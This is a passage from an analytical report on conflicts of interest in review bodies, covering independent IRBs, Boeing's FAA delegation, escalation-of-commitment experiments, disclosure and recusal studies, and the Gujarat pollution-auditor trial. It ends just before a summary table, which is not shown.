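Researchers can also take a study to an independent IRB, usually a company that charges for reviews and has no part in the research. This removes the loyalty to colleagues but gives the board a reason to please its customers. In 2009, GAO tested such boards by inventing a company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) reported the results to Congress.

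GAO's investigators sent the same vague protocol for a medical device to three independent review boards. The device matched several of FDA's examples of "significant risk" devices. One board found the device "probably very safe" and unanimously approved the protocol after asking for a simpler consent form. An employee of the second board called the protocol "junk". A member of the third called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", and the board unanimously rejected it.

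The board that approved the study relied on a false claim that FDA had cleared the device for sale. According to its minutes, the board took this as a reason not to assess the risk further, although a search of FDA's online database would have found no such clearance. It never asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol, even though the second board did. None of the three boards questioned the researcher's forged medical licence.

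Coast IRB, the board that approved the protocol, saw itself as the victim of a fraud. BioWorld reported that Coast's head, Dan Dueber, said IRBs don't have to check applicants' credentials and the board had no reason to doubt them. His defence was reasonable on the licence, which fooled everyone. But the other two boards also believed the company was real and still found the protocol unsafe. Coast stopped taking new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

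All three boards depended on fees for their income, so the desire for fees alone can't explain why one approved the study and two did not. The test also can't show how common such approvals are. GAO picked boards with relatively light paperwork, and even if it had chosen them at random, one approval out of three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. GAO did not test any university boards for comparison.

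In a second part of the test, which gives better evidence of what some customers want, GAO set up a fake IRB with a website and a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. If some proposers choose boards for their speed, a careful board can lose business to a faster one.

Since then, independent boards have reviewed a growing share of research. Their share of the investigational drug research that GAO examined rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, while mergers, partly driven by private equity, reduced the number of these boards. GAO notes that an investor in an independent board may also own part of a company whose study that board is reviewing. Five of the six independent boards in GAO's sample did not let people with business roles serve as members. Some university boards similarly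 excluded officials whose job is to bring in research money.

Nobody knows which kind of board protects people better. GAO found that neither of the two federal agencies that oversee IRBs had assessed how effective IRB reviews are, partly because there is no accepted way to measure it. Inspections, which check whether boards follow the rules, are rare. At FDA's average of 133 inspections a year, visiting each of the about 1,800 organisations that run IRBs once would take more than 13 years. University staff told Klitzman that commercial boards have lower standards, but those boards compete with the universities' own.

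### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Aviation regulators have gone further and let a company's own employees approve parts of its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's staff to act on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint them individually. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose them and set their pay, and they reported to Boeing managers even though they were supposed to represent the FAA.

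Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification, including work on MCAS, to Boeing's representatives.

The House Transportation Committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found direct evidence of pressure. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that in 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing representatives who knew this did not tell the FAA.

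The delay in the simulator is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that a reviewer's employer mattered, because people whose job was to represent the regulator had a warning and kept it inside the company. It doesn't prove that fear or loyalty kept them quiet. They may have thought the design would change, or that telling the FAA was somebody else's job.

Delegation was only one of several causes. Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. It made MCAS much more powerful during development and assumed that pilots would react within seconds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but key FAA certification engineers did not. Indonesian investigators also blamed a badly calibrated replacement sensor and mistakes by maintenance staff and the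 crew.

The FAA's own employees did not always make safer decisions either. After the first 737 MAX crash, they estimated that without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. They warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An advisory panel appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should keep and improve it.

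Congress kept it too, but changed the incentives. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to get FAA approval for the people they pick to do the regulator's work, and penalises managers who interfere with that work. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had left less room for interference. But managers could still retaliate against these employees through decisions on salaries and layoffs.

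### Institutional biosafety committees

Institutional biosafety committees, which review work with genetically modified organisms, are in much the same position as university IRBs. NIH requires them at institutions it funds to do this kind of research. Each committee must have at least five members, two of whom have no other connection to the institution and represent the surrounding community. Members may not review a project that they work on or have a direct financial interest in, but they may review a colleague's project.

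Two outsiders are better than the one an IRB requires, but the other members can still outvote them every time. The institution also nominates them, and they may find it hard to challenge a microbiologist on microbiology. Their main advantage is that they do not have to work with the proposer afterwards.

Much less evidence exists on these committees than on IRBs, and it covers whether they follow the rules, not how well they judge risks. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of committees for the minutes of their meetings. Many sent nothing useful, and some had hardly met. The group was hostile to much of this research, and bad record-keeping does not prove bad review. But its requests did uncover a serious failure at Texas A&M University, where a laboratory worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006. The law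 required the university to report the infection to federal authorities, but it did so only the following year, after the Sunshine Project had asked for its records.

That kind of outside check became easier in June 2025, when NIH began requiring institutions to post their biosafety committees' meeting minutes online. Neighbours and other scientists no longer have to file a request to see whether a committee discussed a project before approving it. But publication may also make members more careful about what they write down, so brief minutes could reflect either little discussion or cautious record-keeping.

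A presidential order of May 2025 called for a new policy on dangerous biological research with more independent oversight, to replace one that relied heavily on institutions to identify and review their own risky projects. It also called for penalties under which an institution could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years if one of its researchers broke the rules. A university that gains from approving a project would then also risk a large loss if it approved the wrong one, but the penalty would give it a stronger reason to keep quiet when something goes wrong.

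## Why people who backed a project are slow to stop it

Approving a project is often only the first decision about it. An IRB checks on a trial while it runs, and a company reviews a new product after launch. The people who approved the project usually also decide whether to continue it. They have a stake in it even if neither they nor their employer would profit from it, because stopping it suggests that they were wrong to approve it.

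Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for people's tendency to keep backing a failing course of action because they are responsible for having started it. In the usual account, someone first chooses a project and puts money or time into it. Bad news then threatens their standing with others and their belief that they make good decisions. To escape that discomfort, they interpret the news in a way that makes the choice right, for example by deciding that the trouble is temporary and more money will fix it. Then they invest more, hoping to prove themselves right. They may be entirely sincere, like the auditors who favoured the company that had hired them.

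Reinterpreting the news is the hardest of these steps to observe. In *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) looked for it in people whose first investment had gone badly. Contrary to a widely cited earlier study, they found no bias in which information people sought. If people do distort the evidence, they probably do so when they interpret it.

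### Staw's experiment and its replications

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 undergraduates to play a company's financial officer. Half of them chose which of two divisions should get $10 million. The other half learned that a different officer had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results. For some students, the chosen division had recovered while the other declined, and for the rest it was the reverse. Finally, the students split another $20 million between the divisions, and Staw measured their commitment to the division chosen earlier by how much they gave it.

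Students who had made the first choice themselves gave that division more money, by about half a standard deviation. Students also gave more after bad results than after good ones. The experiment became famous for finding that responsibility for the first choice made more difference when the results were bad, as if people were trying to fix their own mistakes by spending more.

That last result has not replicated well. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment online with 400 people, using the same or very similar materials. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the originally chosen division, in millions of dollars.

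| | Made the first choice | Inherited the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| The division had done well | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| The division had done badly | 8.41 | 6.99 |

Responsibility mattered about as much as it had for Staw's students. But people gave less money after bad results than after good ones, and responsibility had no detectably larger effect when results were bad. Those who had picked a failing division gave it 42% of the new money on average, so they were moving away from it, though less than people who had inherited it. An earlier replication with 365 Polish speakers, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), found no escalation. Dhanda and colleagues suggest that translating the materials may have affected the result.

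The new figures look more like a general attachment to one's own choice than a special urge to defend failures. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, explain such attachment by noting that someone who picks a division normally prefers it to the other one, whereas someone who inherits the choice may have preferred the alternative. In their two experiments, responsibility had no effect beyond this difference in preference, and people who had inherited a choice they agreed with reinvested about as much as those who had made the choice themselves. The same selection problem makes votes by advisers with company ties hard to interpret. The findings also mean that a new decision-maker who already likes the project may be no quicker to stop it.

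According to Jackson and colleagues (2018), a 2012 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies by Sleesman and colleagues found strong evidence that the more money or time people have spent on a project, the more they escalate their commitment to it. Most experiments in this field use imaginary money, though, and students with nothing at risk may behave differently from managers whose jobs depend on the outcome.

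### Managers with a failing product

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, ran experiments in which senior executives decided whether to withdraw a new product after a failed launch. The executives showed a strong bias towards keeping it. The researchers then tested five ways of reducing that bias. Neither giving executives better information nor having them commit at launch to their own withdrawal rule helped much. Committing them to a predetermined rule or handing the decision to someone new worked best.

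Jeffrey Schmidt and Roger Calantone ran two experiments on the stages before a product's launch. *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* reports the first, in which managers decided at each stage of an imaginary project whether to continue. They were more committed when the product was highly innovative than when it was a small improvement on an existing one. The second experiment, published in 2002, compared managers who had started a project with managers who took it over later. Those who had started it were less likely to see that it was failing, felt more committed to it and were more likely to keep funding it.

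The result for innovative products should concern anyone who reviews new technology, but the managers were not clearly mistaken. A poor sales forecast is weaker evidence about a product with no precedent than about a new flavour of yoghurt, so a manager has some reason to discount it. The difference between founders and successors is harder to justify this way, because both were judging the same project.

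### Bank managers and loan officers

Banks offer evidence from real decisions, since a bad loan is a failing project that somebody chose to fund. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. After senior managers left, banks set aside more money for expected losses and wrote off more bad loans. Losses did not predict departures, so the pattern was not simply due to banks firing managers whose loans had gone wrong.

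New managers may have been more honest about the loans, but they also had a motive to exaggerate the losses, because large write-offs in the first year put the blame on a predecessor and make later years look better. To tell which they did, researchers need to know whether the reported losses were accurate.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, could check this. They studied a large multinational bank in Argentina whose policy was that a loan officer should handle the same company for no more than three years. Officers recommended how much to lend and also rated each borrower's risk every month, from 1 (safest) to 5, so a downgrade could reflect badly on their own earlier advice. The study covered 100 officers and 1,248 companies. (The figures here come from a 2008 version of the paper.)

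During the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic than other banks' ratings of the same companies, and they predicted defaults less well. After adjustment for the other banks' ratings, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1 by the end of the second year, but were 28 percentage points more likely to by the end of the third, when a successor might soon arrive. New officers' ratings were about as informative as their predecessors', which suggests that the new officers were not inventing problems to make their predecessors look bad.

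The improvement came before any handover and also appeared among officers who ended up keeping their borrowers, so the prospect of a successor was enough to cause it. Officers had good reason to worry about being replaced. Downgrading a company in the third year cut the number of companies they later managed by 15%, and the damage to their careers was two to four times as large if a successor exposed the problem.

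A simplified version of the researchers' model, with invented numbers, shows why rotation changes what an officer should do. Suppose the bank thinks an officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled officer's loans turn out well 80% of the time and an unskilled officer's 20%. A skilled officer notices a troubled loan 75% of the time and an unskilled one 25%. If the bank expects officers to report what they notice, it can use Bayes' theorem to update its opinion of the officer's skill.

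| What happens | Chance that the officer is skilled, in the bank's view |
|---|---|
| The officer reports trouble | 43% |
| The officer stays silent and has no successor | 52% |
| The officer stays silent and a successor reports trouble | 8% |
| The officer stays silent and a successor reports nothing | 62% |

An officer who has noticed trouble does better by staying silent if there is no rotation. Rotation makes reporting the better choice because the successor has an even chance of noticing the trouble too, so silence leads to 8% or 62%, an average of 35%.

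The officers in the model know the loan is bad and hide it, whereas people who escalate in the way Staw described have convinced themselves that the project is sound. The threat of exposure works on the officers but has little effect on people who see nothing to expose. Any benefit from replacing those people has to come from the successor's own judgement.

### Choosing someone else to stop the project

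The experiments with managers support giving the second decision to a new person. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this in a working organisation and found that separating the two decisions reduced escalation under some conditions.

It may matter who takes over the decision, however. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) used a version of Staw's task in which someone else had made the first, failing choice. Students asked to imagine that person's thoughts and feelings put more money into the failing division than students told to stay objective. In another experiment, economics students who wrote about a time they had worked with others also put in more than those who wrote about working alone. The three experiments had only 55, 54 and 33 participants, and two of the results only just reached statistical significance, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.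 If the effect is real, a close colleague is a poor choice of replacement, and an IRB whose members see the investigator every week would have trouble finding a more distant person among them.

People may find it easier to abandon a goal they inherited than one they set themselves. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) describes two experiments by Lee and colleagues in which people escalated their commitment most when they had set the project's goal, less when someone else had assigned it, and least when they had inherited it. Responsibility did not explain the pattern. A new reviewer may therefore help partly by dropping the original goal.

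Newcomers also know less. Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025), in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, found that high staff turnover made banks worse at producing information and increased their risk, especially when experienced people left. Planned rotation avoids some of this disruption, but loans can get worse near the end of an officer's term. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) studied an Indian bank whose officers also moved after about three years and made one-year loans to farmers who kept no accounts and filed no tax returns. Loans from the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, and those from the last month were 22% more likely.

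Bhowal and colleagues think that officers took less care over loans that would come due after another officer had taken over. Loans did worse even when the officer was due to move but stayed, so a successor's inexperience cannot be the whole explanation. Because so little was written down, the bank could not tell whether the first officer had chosen the borrower badly or the second had failed to collect. Where there was a record, rotation still had some of its good effect. Officers near the end of their term were less likely to lend to people who had defaulted before.

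The contrast with Argentina suggests that rotation works when a successor can check the predecessor's work. A review committee could rotate members fairly safely if its decisions rest on test results and written reasons. If they rest on a member's private impression of whether a laboratory is careful, the successor has nothing to check, and the committee loses that impression when the member leaves.

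### Stopping rules fixed in advance

Stopping rules that managers set for themselves worked poorly in Boulding, Morgan and Staelin's experiments. Writing a rule before the results arrive should keep people from explaining bad results away. A company might decide at launch, for example, to withdraw a product if sales stay below a certain level for six months. The experiments did not show why the self-set rules failed, but a manager who wrote the rule can easily decide that it was too strict or that circumstances have changed. A predetermined rule written by someone else is harder to treat as one's own opinion. The thresholds that AI companies set for their own releases could have the same weakness as self-set rules.

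Even a stopping rule with outside backing does not settle every case. Biogen ended its aducanumab trials after an interim analysis, then returned to the drug when later data from one trial looked better. That decision might have been escalation or a sensible response to new evidence. A rule can help here only if it also specifies in advance what evidence would justify restarting and who decides.

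Another proposal is to hold people accountable for how they reached a decision rather than for how it turned out. Simonson and Staw reported in *Deescalation strategies* that this reduced escalation. In 2021, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues copied the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and did not find the effect. They also did not find it in a second experiment that made people more strongly accountable, so there is little reason to rely on this approach.

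### When carrying on is right

Continuing a project after bad news can make sense, even though people often call it throwing good money after bad, because a half-finished project costs less to complete than a new one. Suppose a project costs $100 million and earns $150 million if it works and nothing if it fails. It is worth starting only if the chance of success is above 67%. Once the company has spent $80 million, finishing costs another $20 million, which is worthwhile at any chance above 13%. If bad news then cuts the chance from 80% to 30%, the company should still finish the project, although it would not have been worth starting at those odds.

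This reasoning applies much less to harm that falls on other people. Money already spent on a project does not make it safer. Wrongly rejecting a nearly finished project can be a greater loss, because the public would lose something almost ready to use. But if a committee starts from the 1% risk limit in the earlier examples, doubling that loss raises the limit only to about 2%.

Organisations may also learn more from projects they should have stopped than from those they wrongly stopped, because the first kind fail visibly while the second usually disappear unless a competitor succeeds with the same idea. In two experiments with a total of 302 participants, Nickel and colleagues found that both kinds of mistake could affect how innovation managers judged a later, unrelated project. After continuing with a failing project, managers expected to regret doing so again, and those less preoccupied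 with avoiding losses became less likely to persist. After dropping a project that turned out well, those most focused on gains became more likely to persist with the next failing one.

It may be possible to keep an experienced decision-maker without the bias. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, presented the first investment as a real option, which gives the chance to continue later but no obligation to. People who had made the first decision on those terms saw later bad news as more negative and more important, and they escalated their commitment less. The researchers concluded that it was better to keep the same person than to bring in a new one. A committee could try something similar by approving one stage of a project at a time and naming, with each approval, the result it will review before deciding on the next stage.

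## Disclosure, recusal and who chooses and pays the reviewer

A committee member with a personal stake in a decision can disclose it, give it up or step aside. Whoever runs the committee can also change who picks the members and who pays them. Almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency*. Disclosure takes little effort, and everyone keeps their income and their vote. But it protects a decision only if listeners know how much to discount a conflicted person's advice, and if that person doesn't change the advice to offset the discount.

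### Advice about a jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both conditions on 147 students. The figures come from Cain's dissertation of the same name. In each of six rounds, an adviser who knew that a jar of coins held between $10 and $30 examined it closely and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. Estimators earned more for closer guesses.

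Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Some estimators paired with advisers in the second group saw a note about this incentive in large bold type right under the adviser's suggestion, and the rest saw no note.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy (disclosed) | Adviser gains from high guesses (hidden) | Adviser gains from high guesses (disclosed) |
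|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's average earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest made advisers exaggerate more than twice as much. Estimators who knew of the conflict seemed more sceptical, as their guesses averaged $7.64 away from the advice, compared with $5.17 without disclosure, though chance could explain that difference. The extra $2.47 did not offset the extra $4 of exaggeration, and estimators made larger errors with disclosure. They also earned less, although that result just missed statistical significance.

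This experiment is less convincing than its fame suggests, because the jars held $18.16 on average, almost exactly the average guess in the last column. People tended to underestimate the coins, so exaggerated advice pulled the average towards the truth, even though individual guesses were further off. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people took part and estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those who disclosed it suggested $255,394. Disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly more, which tended to bring their guesses closer to the truth, but advisers had again raised their suggestions.

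Listeners discount too little partly because it is hard to ignore a number after seeing it. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million. Some first saw a suggestion of 422 million and others 141 million. The experimenters warned some students that the number came from someone trying to push their answer up, and others that the person was trying to push it down. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, but the warnings had no significant effect. Listeners may also picture a conflicted adviser as a liar and relax when theirs seems honest, even though the auditors and agents in the experiments on sincere bias were probably honest and still biased.

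Advisers have two reasons to exaggerate after disclosing. One is strategic, since an adviser who expects a discount can raise the figure to offset it. The other is moral licensing, in which an adviser who has done something creditable, such as giving a fair warning, may then feel free to behave worse. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) studied both mechanisms in later experiments. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy), which reports another coin-jar experiment, found that concern for their reputation restrained advisers only when they did not have to disclose.

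### When advisers can avoid the conflict

The advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not turn down the incentive to exaggerate. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when advisers can. Advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a grid of 900, while their partners saw only nine squares of it. The partner earned $5 for a guess within 10 dots of the truth. In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the partner guessed too high, but in the other two, advisers could choose between $5 for an accurate guess and $10 for a guess at least 100 dots too high.

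| | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: advisers could not avoid the conflict** | | |
| Average advice, in dots above the true number | 29 | 92 |
| Partners who guessed correctly | 28% | 13% |
| **Experiment 2: advisers had a choice** | | |
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% |
| Average advice, in dots above the true number | 62 | 8 |
| Partners who guessed correctly | 14% | 35% |
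| **Experiment 3: advisers had a choice** | | |
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% |
| Average advice, in dots above the true number | 57 | 23 |
| Partners who guessed correctly | 30% | 51% |

Disclosure worked in these experiments by changing which advisers had a conflict of interest. In the second experiment, advisers who rejected the conflict earned $1.79, about half the $3.33 earned by those who accepted it, and most gave an ethical reason for rejecting it. Those who accepted it still inflated their advice, and disclosure did not significantly change how much. In the third experiment, some advisers could choose whether to disclose. Only 24% of them accepted the conflict, and everyone who rejected it chose to disclose to their partner.

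The sums were tiny, and someone who gives up $10 in an online game might not give up a consulting contract. Sah and Loewenstein mention that drug companies' spending on marketing in Washington, DC, including gifts to doctors, fell between 2007 and 2010 after the city made them report it. These sums were much larger, but there was no comparison group, and 2008 was a bad year for marketing budgets in general.

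This makes the timing of disclosure important for a committee. A scientist who learns before joining that the committee will publish members' interests can sell the shares or turn down the speaking fees, but someone who fills in a form the week before a vote can only report the tie. A university employee on the university's own IRB has a stake in its research that they can't drop without leaving the job, so disclosure there is more like the first experiment than the other two.

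Laboratory studies disagree about how much disclosure helps once a conflict exists. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure made advice less biased when advisers thought the setting called for putting clients first, and more biased when they thought it called for self-interest. Disclosure would therefore work better in professions with a strong sense of duty. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are more sceptical. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Colleagues would not see such clear signs of bias in a committee member who has sincerely talked himself into liking a drug.

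Committee members have an advantage over the estimators, who each had a single adviser, because they can compare a conflicted colleague's view with the views of members who have no conflict. The legal scholar Christopher Robertson found that disclosure improved lay people's decisions when unbiased advisers were also available. But committee members also have to keep working with the colleague. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four experiments in which disclosure made people trust advice less, but also worry that rejecting it would look like an accusation. Three of the experiments used imagined medical visits, and none used a committee. The same worry could easily arise on an IRB, where members may see the discloser every week.

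### What the 2007 law changed at the FDA

Recusal keeps a member with a conflict of interest out of the decision, so nobody has to work out how far to discount that member's opinion. The best-documented attempt to use it more widely is the FDA Amendments Act, which became law in September 2007. Congress added the act's conflict-of-interest provisions after bad publicity about FDA's process, according to *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest* (Williams, 2009).

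The Act bars advisers from meetings whose outcome could affect their own or their immediate family's financial interests. FDA explained at the time that this rule covered all its committees and replaced a narrower one for certain meetings on drugs and biologics. FDA can grant a waiver, but it must publish the type and size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver on its website. The Act also limited waivers, and the limit fell each year until Congress removed it in 2012.

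Gentilini and colleagues reported that members' conflicts fell after 2007. There was no similar fall among public speakers, whom the Act did not exclude, so it is less likely that members' conflicts fell because drug companies were generally retreating from medicine. The reported fall covers only interests that FDA counts, which leaves out the indirect ties that patient and consumer representatives have through their organisations.

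FDA now grants very few waivers. GAO examined 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, held between 2018 and 2025. FDA invited about 29 members to each meeting, and there were 15 recusals and one waiver in total. In seven other cases, FDA let a member take part despite an "appearance issue", such as a close relationship with someone involved, that might make people doubt the member's impartiality. Outsiders can't check whether FDA made the right decisions. It has never finalised the guidance on how it judges financial conflicts, more than 13 years after a law required it, and says that ethics regulations generally prevent it from disclosing details of the seven authorisations.

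It is less clear whether committees gave better advice as a result. Cooper and Golec found that expertise fell and approval votes rose after the Act, presumably the opposite of what its supporters wanted, although approval votes may have risen because FDA was sending more drugs to committees. An earlier version of their study, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also found that members' expertise and links to advocacy groups predicted votes better than financial interests did. If so, the Act may have left a stronger influence on votes in place than the one it removed.

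### Which ties are worth excluding

Excluding a member improves a committee only if the replacement judges better than the excluded person would have, bias included. Suppose an expert with no ties votes correctly on 70% of drugs, good or bad, and that the best available replacement gets 60% right. Suppose also that the odds ratios in Pham-Kanter's study of FDA votes, 1.49 for a tie to the sponsor alone and 4.97 for a seat on its advisory board, were entirely due to bias. (The 70% and 60% are invented.)

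| Member | Votes against a bad drug | Votes for a good drug |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with no ties | 70% | 70% |
| Expert with a tie to the sponsor alone | 61% | 78% |
| Expert on the sponsor's advisory board | 32% | 92% |
| Less expert replacement with no ties | 60% | 60% |

An expert with an ordinary tie to the sponsor is slightly better than the replacement at stopping bad drugs and much better at recognising good ones, so excluding that person would be a mistake. A member of the sponsor's advisory board would vote to approve two-thirds of bad drugs, so the replacement is much safer wherever a false approval is the worse error. These comparisons support barring only the strongest ties, but the estimate for advisory board members is very uncertain. At the low end of its confidence interval, such a member would vote against 59% of bad drugs, about as many as the replacement.

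Whether a committee should exclude reviewers with ties depends on whether it can find equally good replacements. In a large field such as cardiology, there may be enough leading experts without ties to exclude everyone who has one. In a small field, a strict rule may remove most of the people who understand the proposal. An IRB in Klitzman's interviews lost its only cardiologist this way, so a single institution can have the same problem even in a large field.

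A committee can also take away a conflicted expert's vote but still ask them for information. For example, FDA invites some researchers to present their work as guest speakers. This keeps the expert's knowledge available, but a persuasive speaker can influence several votes, and GAO notes that FDA doesn't publish how it handles speakers' conflicts either. It would be safer to have the expert answer members' factual questions and leave the room before the members discuss the decision.

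Removing one category of member is simpler but may achieve little. In April 2025, the head of the FDA announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees where the law allowed, citing low public trust. These representatives had never had a vote, and everyone knew they represented industry.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Changing who chooses and pays the reviewer goes further than disclosure or recusal, because it removes a reason to please the proposer. The best test comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke. The factory chose and paid the auditor. Commercial IRBs are chosen and paid in much the same way, and AI companies also choose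 their outside assessors.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial. It covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half to have their audits under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
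- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's figures matched these repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

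The old system had rules against cheating. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for false reports. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported.

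To find out how false the reports were, the researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at some plants under the old rules. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and other particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. A reading slightly below the limit keeps the client out of trouble without looking suspicious.

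Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied. These firms already knew how to do an honest audit, so better auditors joining the trial can't explain the result.

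Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

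The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Pollution still fell, which fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened to close the plant or had its electricity cut off in more than 70% of the cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from honest reports, and they cleaned up without necessarily getting within the limit. If the regulator had ignored the reports, more honest auditing might have made them more accurate without reducing pollution.

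### Why the trial cannot credit one rule

Every plant in the new system got all the reforms together, so the trial can't show which one worked. With only 473 plants, testing each reform separately would have left groups too small to give useful answers. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms depend on one another. If auditors get a fixed fee from a central fund but plants still choose them, a plant can look for a lenient one. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. An auditor who gets a higher fee but whose work isn't checked can keep the money and make up the numbers, or take a bribe as well.

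There are some clues about the effects of two parts of the new rules, the accuracy-based pay and the checks on auditors' work. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new rules, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. The other plants showed no similar jump. Near the end of the trial, auditing firms whose work had recently been checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they now expected checks there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have changed at the same time.

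Nobody has tested the central fund on its own, but a committee might copy only the fund because paying reviewers this way is often the easiest part to adopt. Checking their work costs more and can embarrass people. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the whole package at roughly $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300.

The repeat measurements are also the hardest part to transfer to a committee. Someone can check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney two weeks later, but no measurement can show whether an IRB was right that a trial's risks were reasonable. A second board could review the same proposal without knowing the first board's decision, but paying reviewers to agree with the second board could instead reward whatever opinion is most common. Paying for accuracy works better for the factual parts of a review, such as whether a safety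 test produces the same result when somebody else runs it.

The auditors' problem also differed from the sincere bias that psychologists worry about. Many of the auditors were making up numbers, and they stopped when lying was no longer profitable. A scientist who sincerely overrates a colleague's project isn't weighing the rewards of a false report, so changing those rewards may have less effect. Random assignment might still help with this bias, since a reviewer from elsewhere has no colleague to please, but the trial did not test that.

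### How well each remedy has done

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they work. It has separate columns for the interests people hold or report, the judgements they make, and what happens afterwards, because a policy can improve the first without changing the other two.

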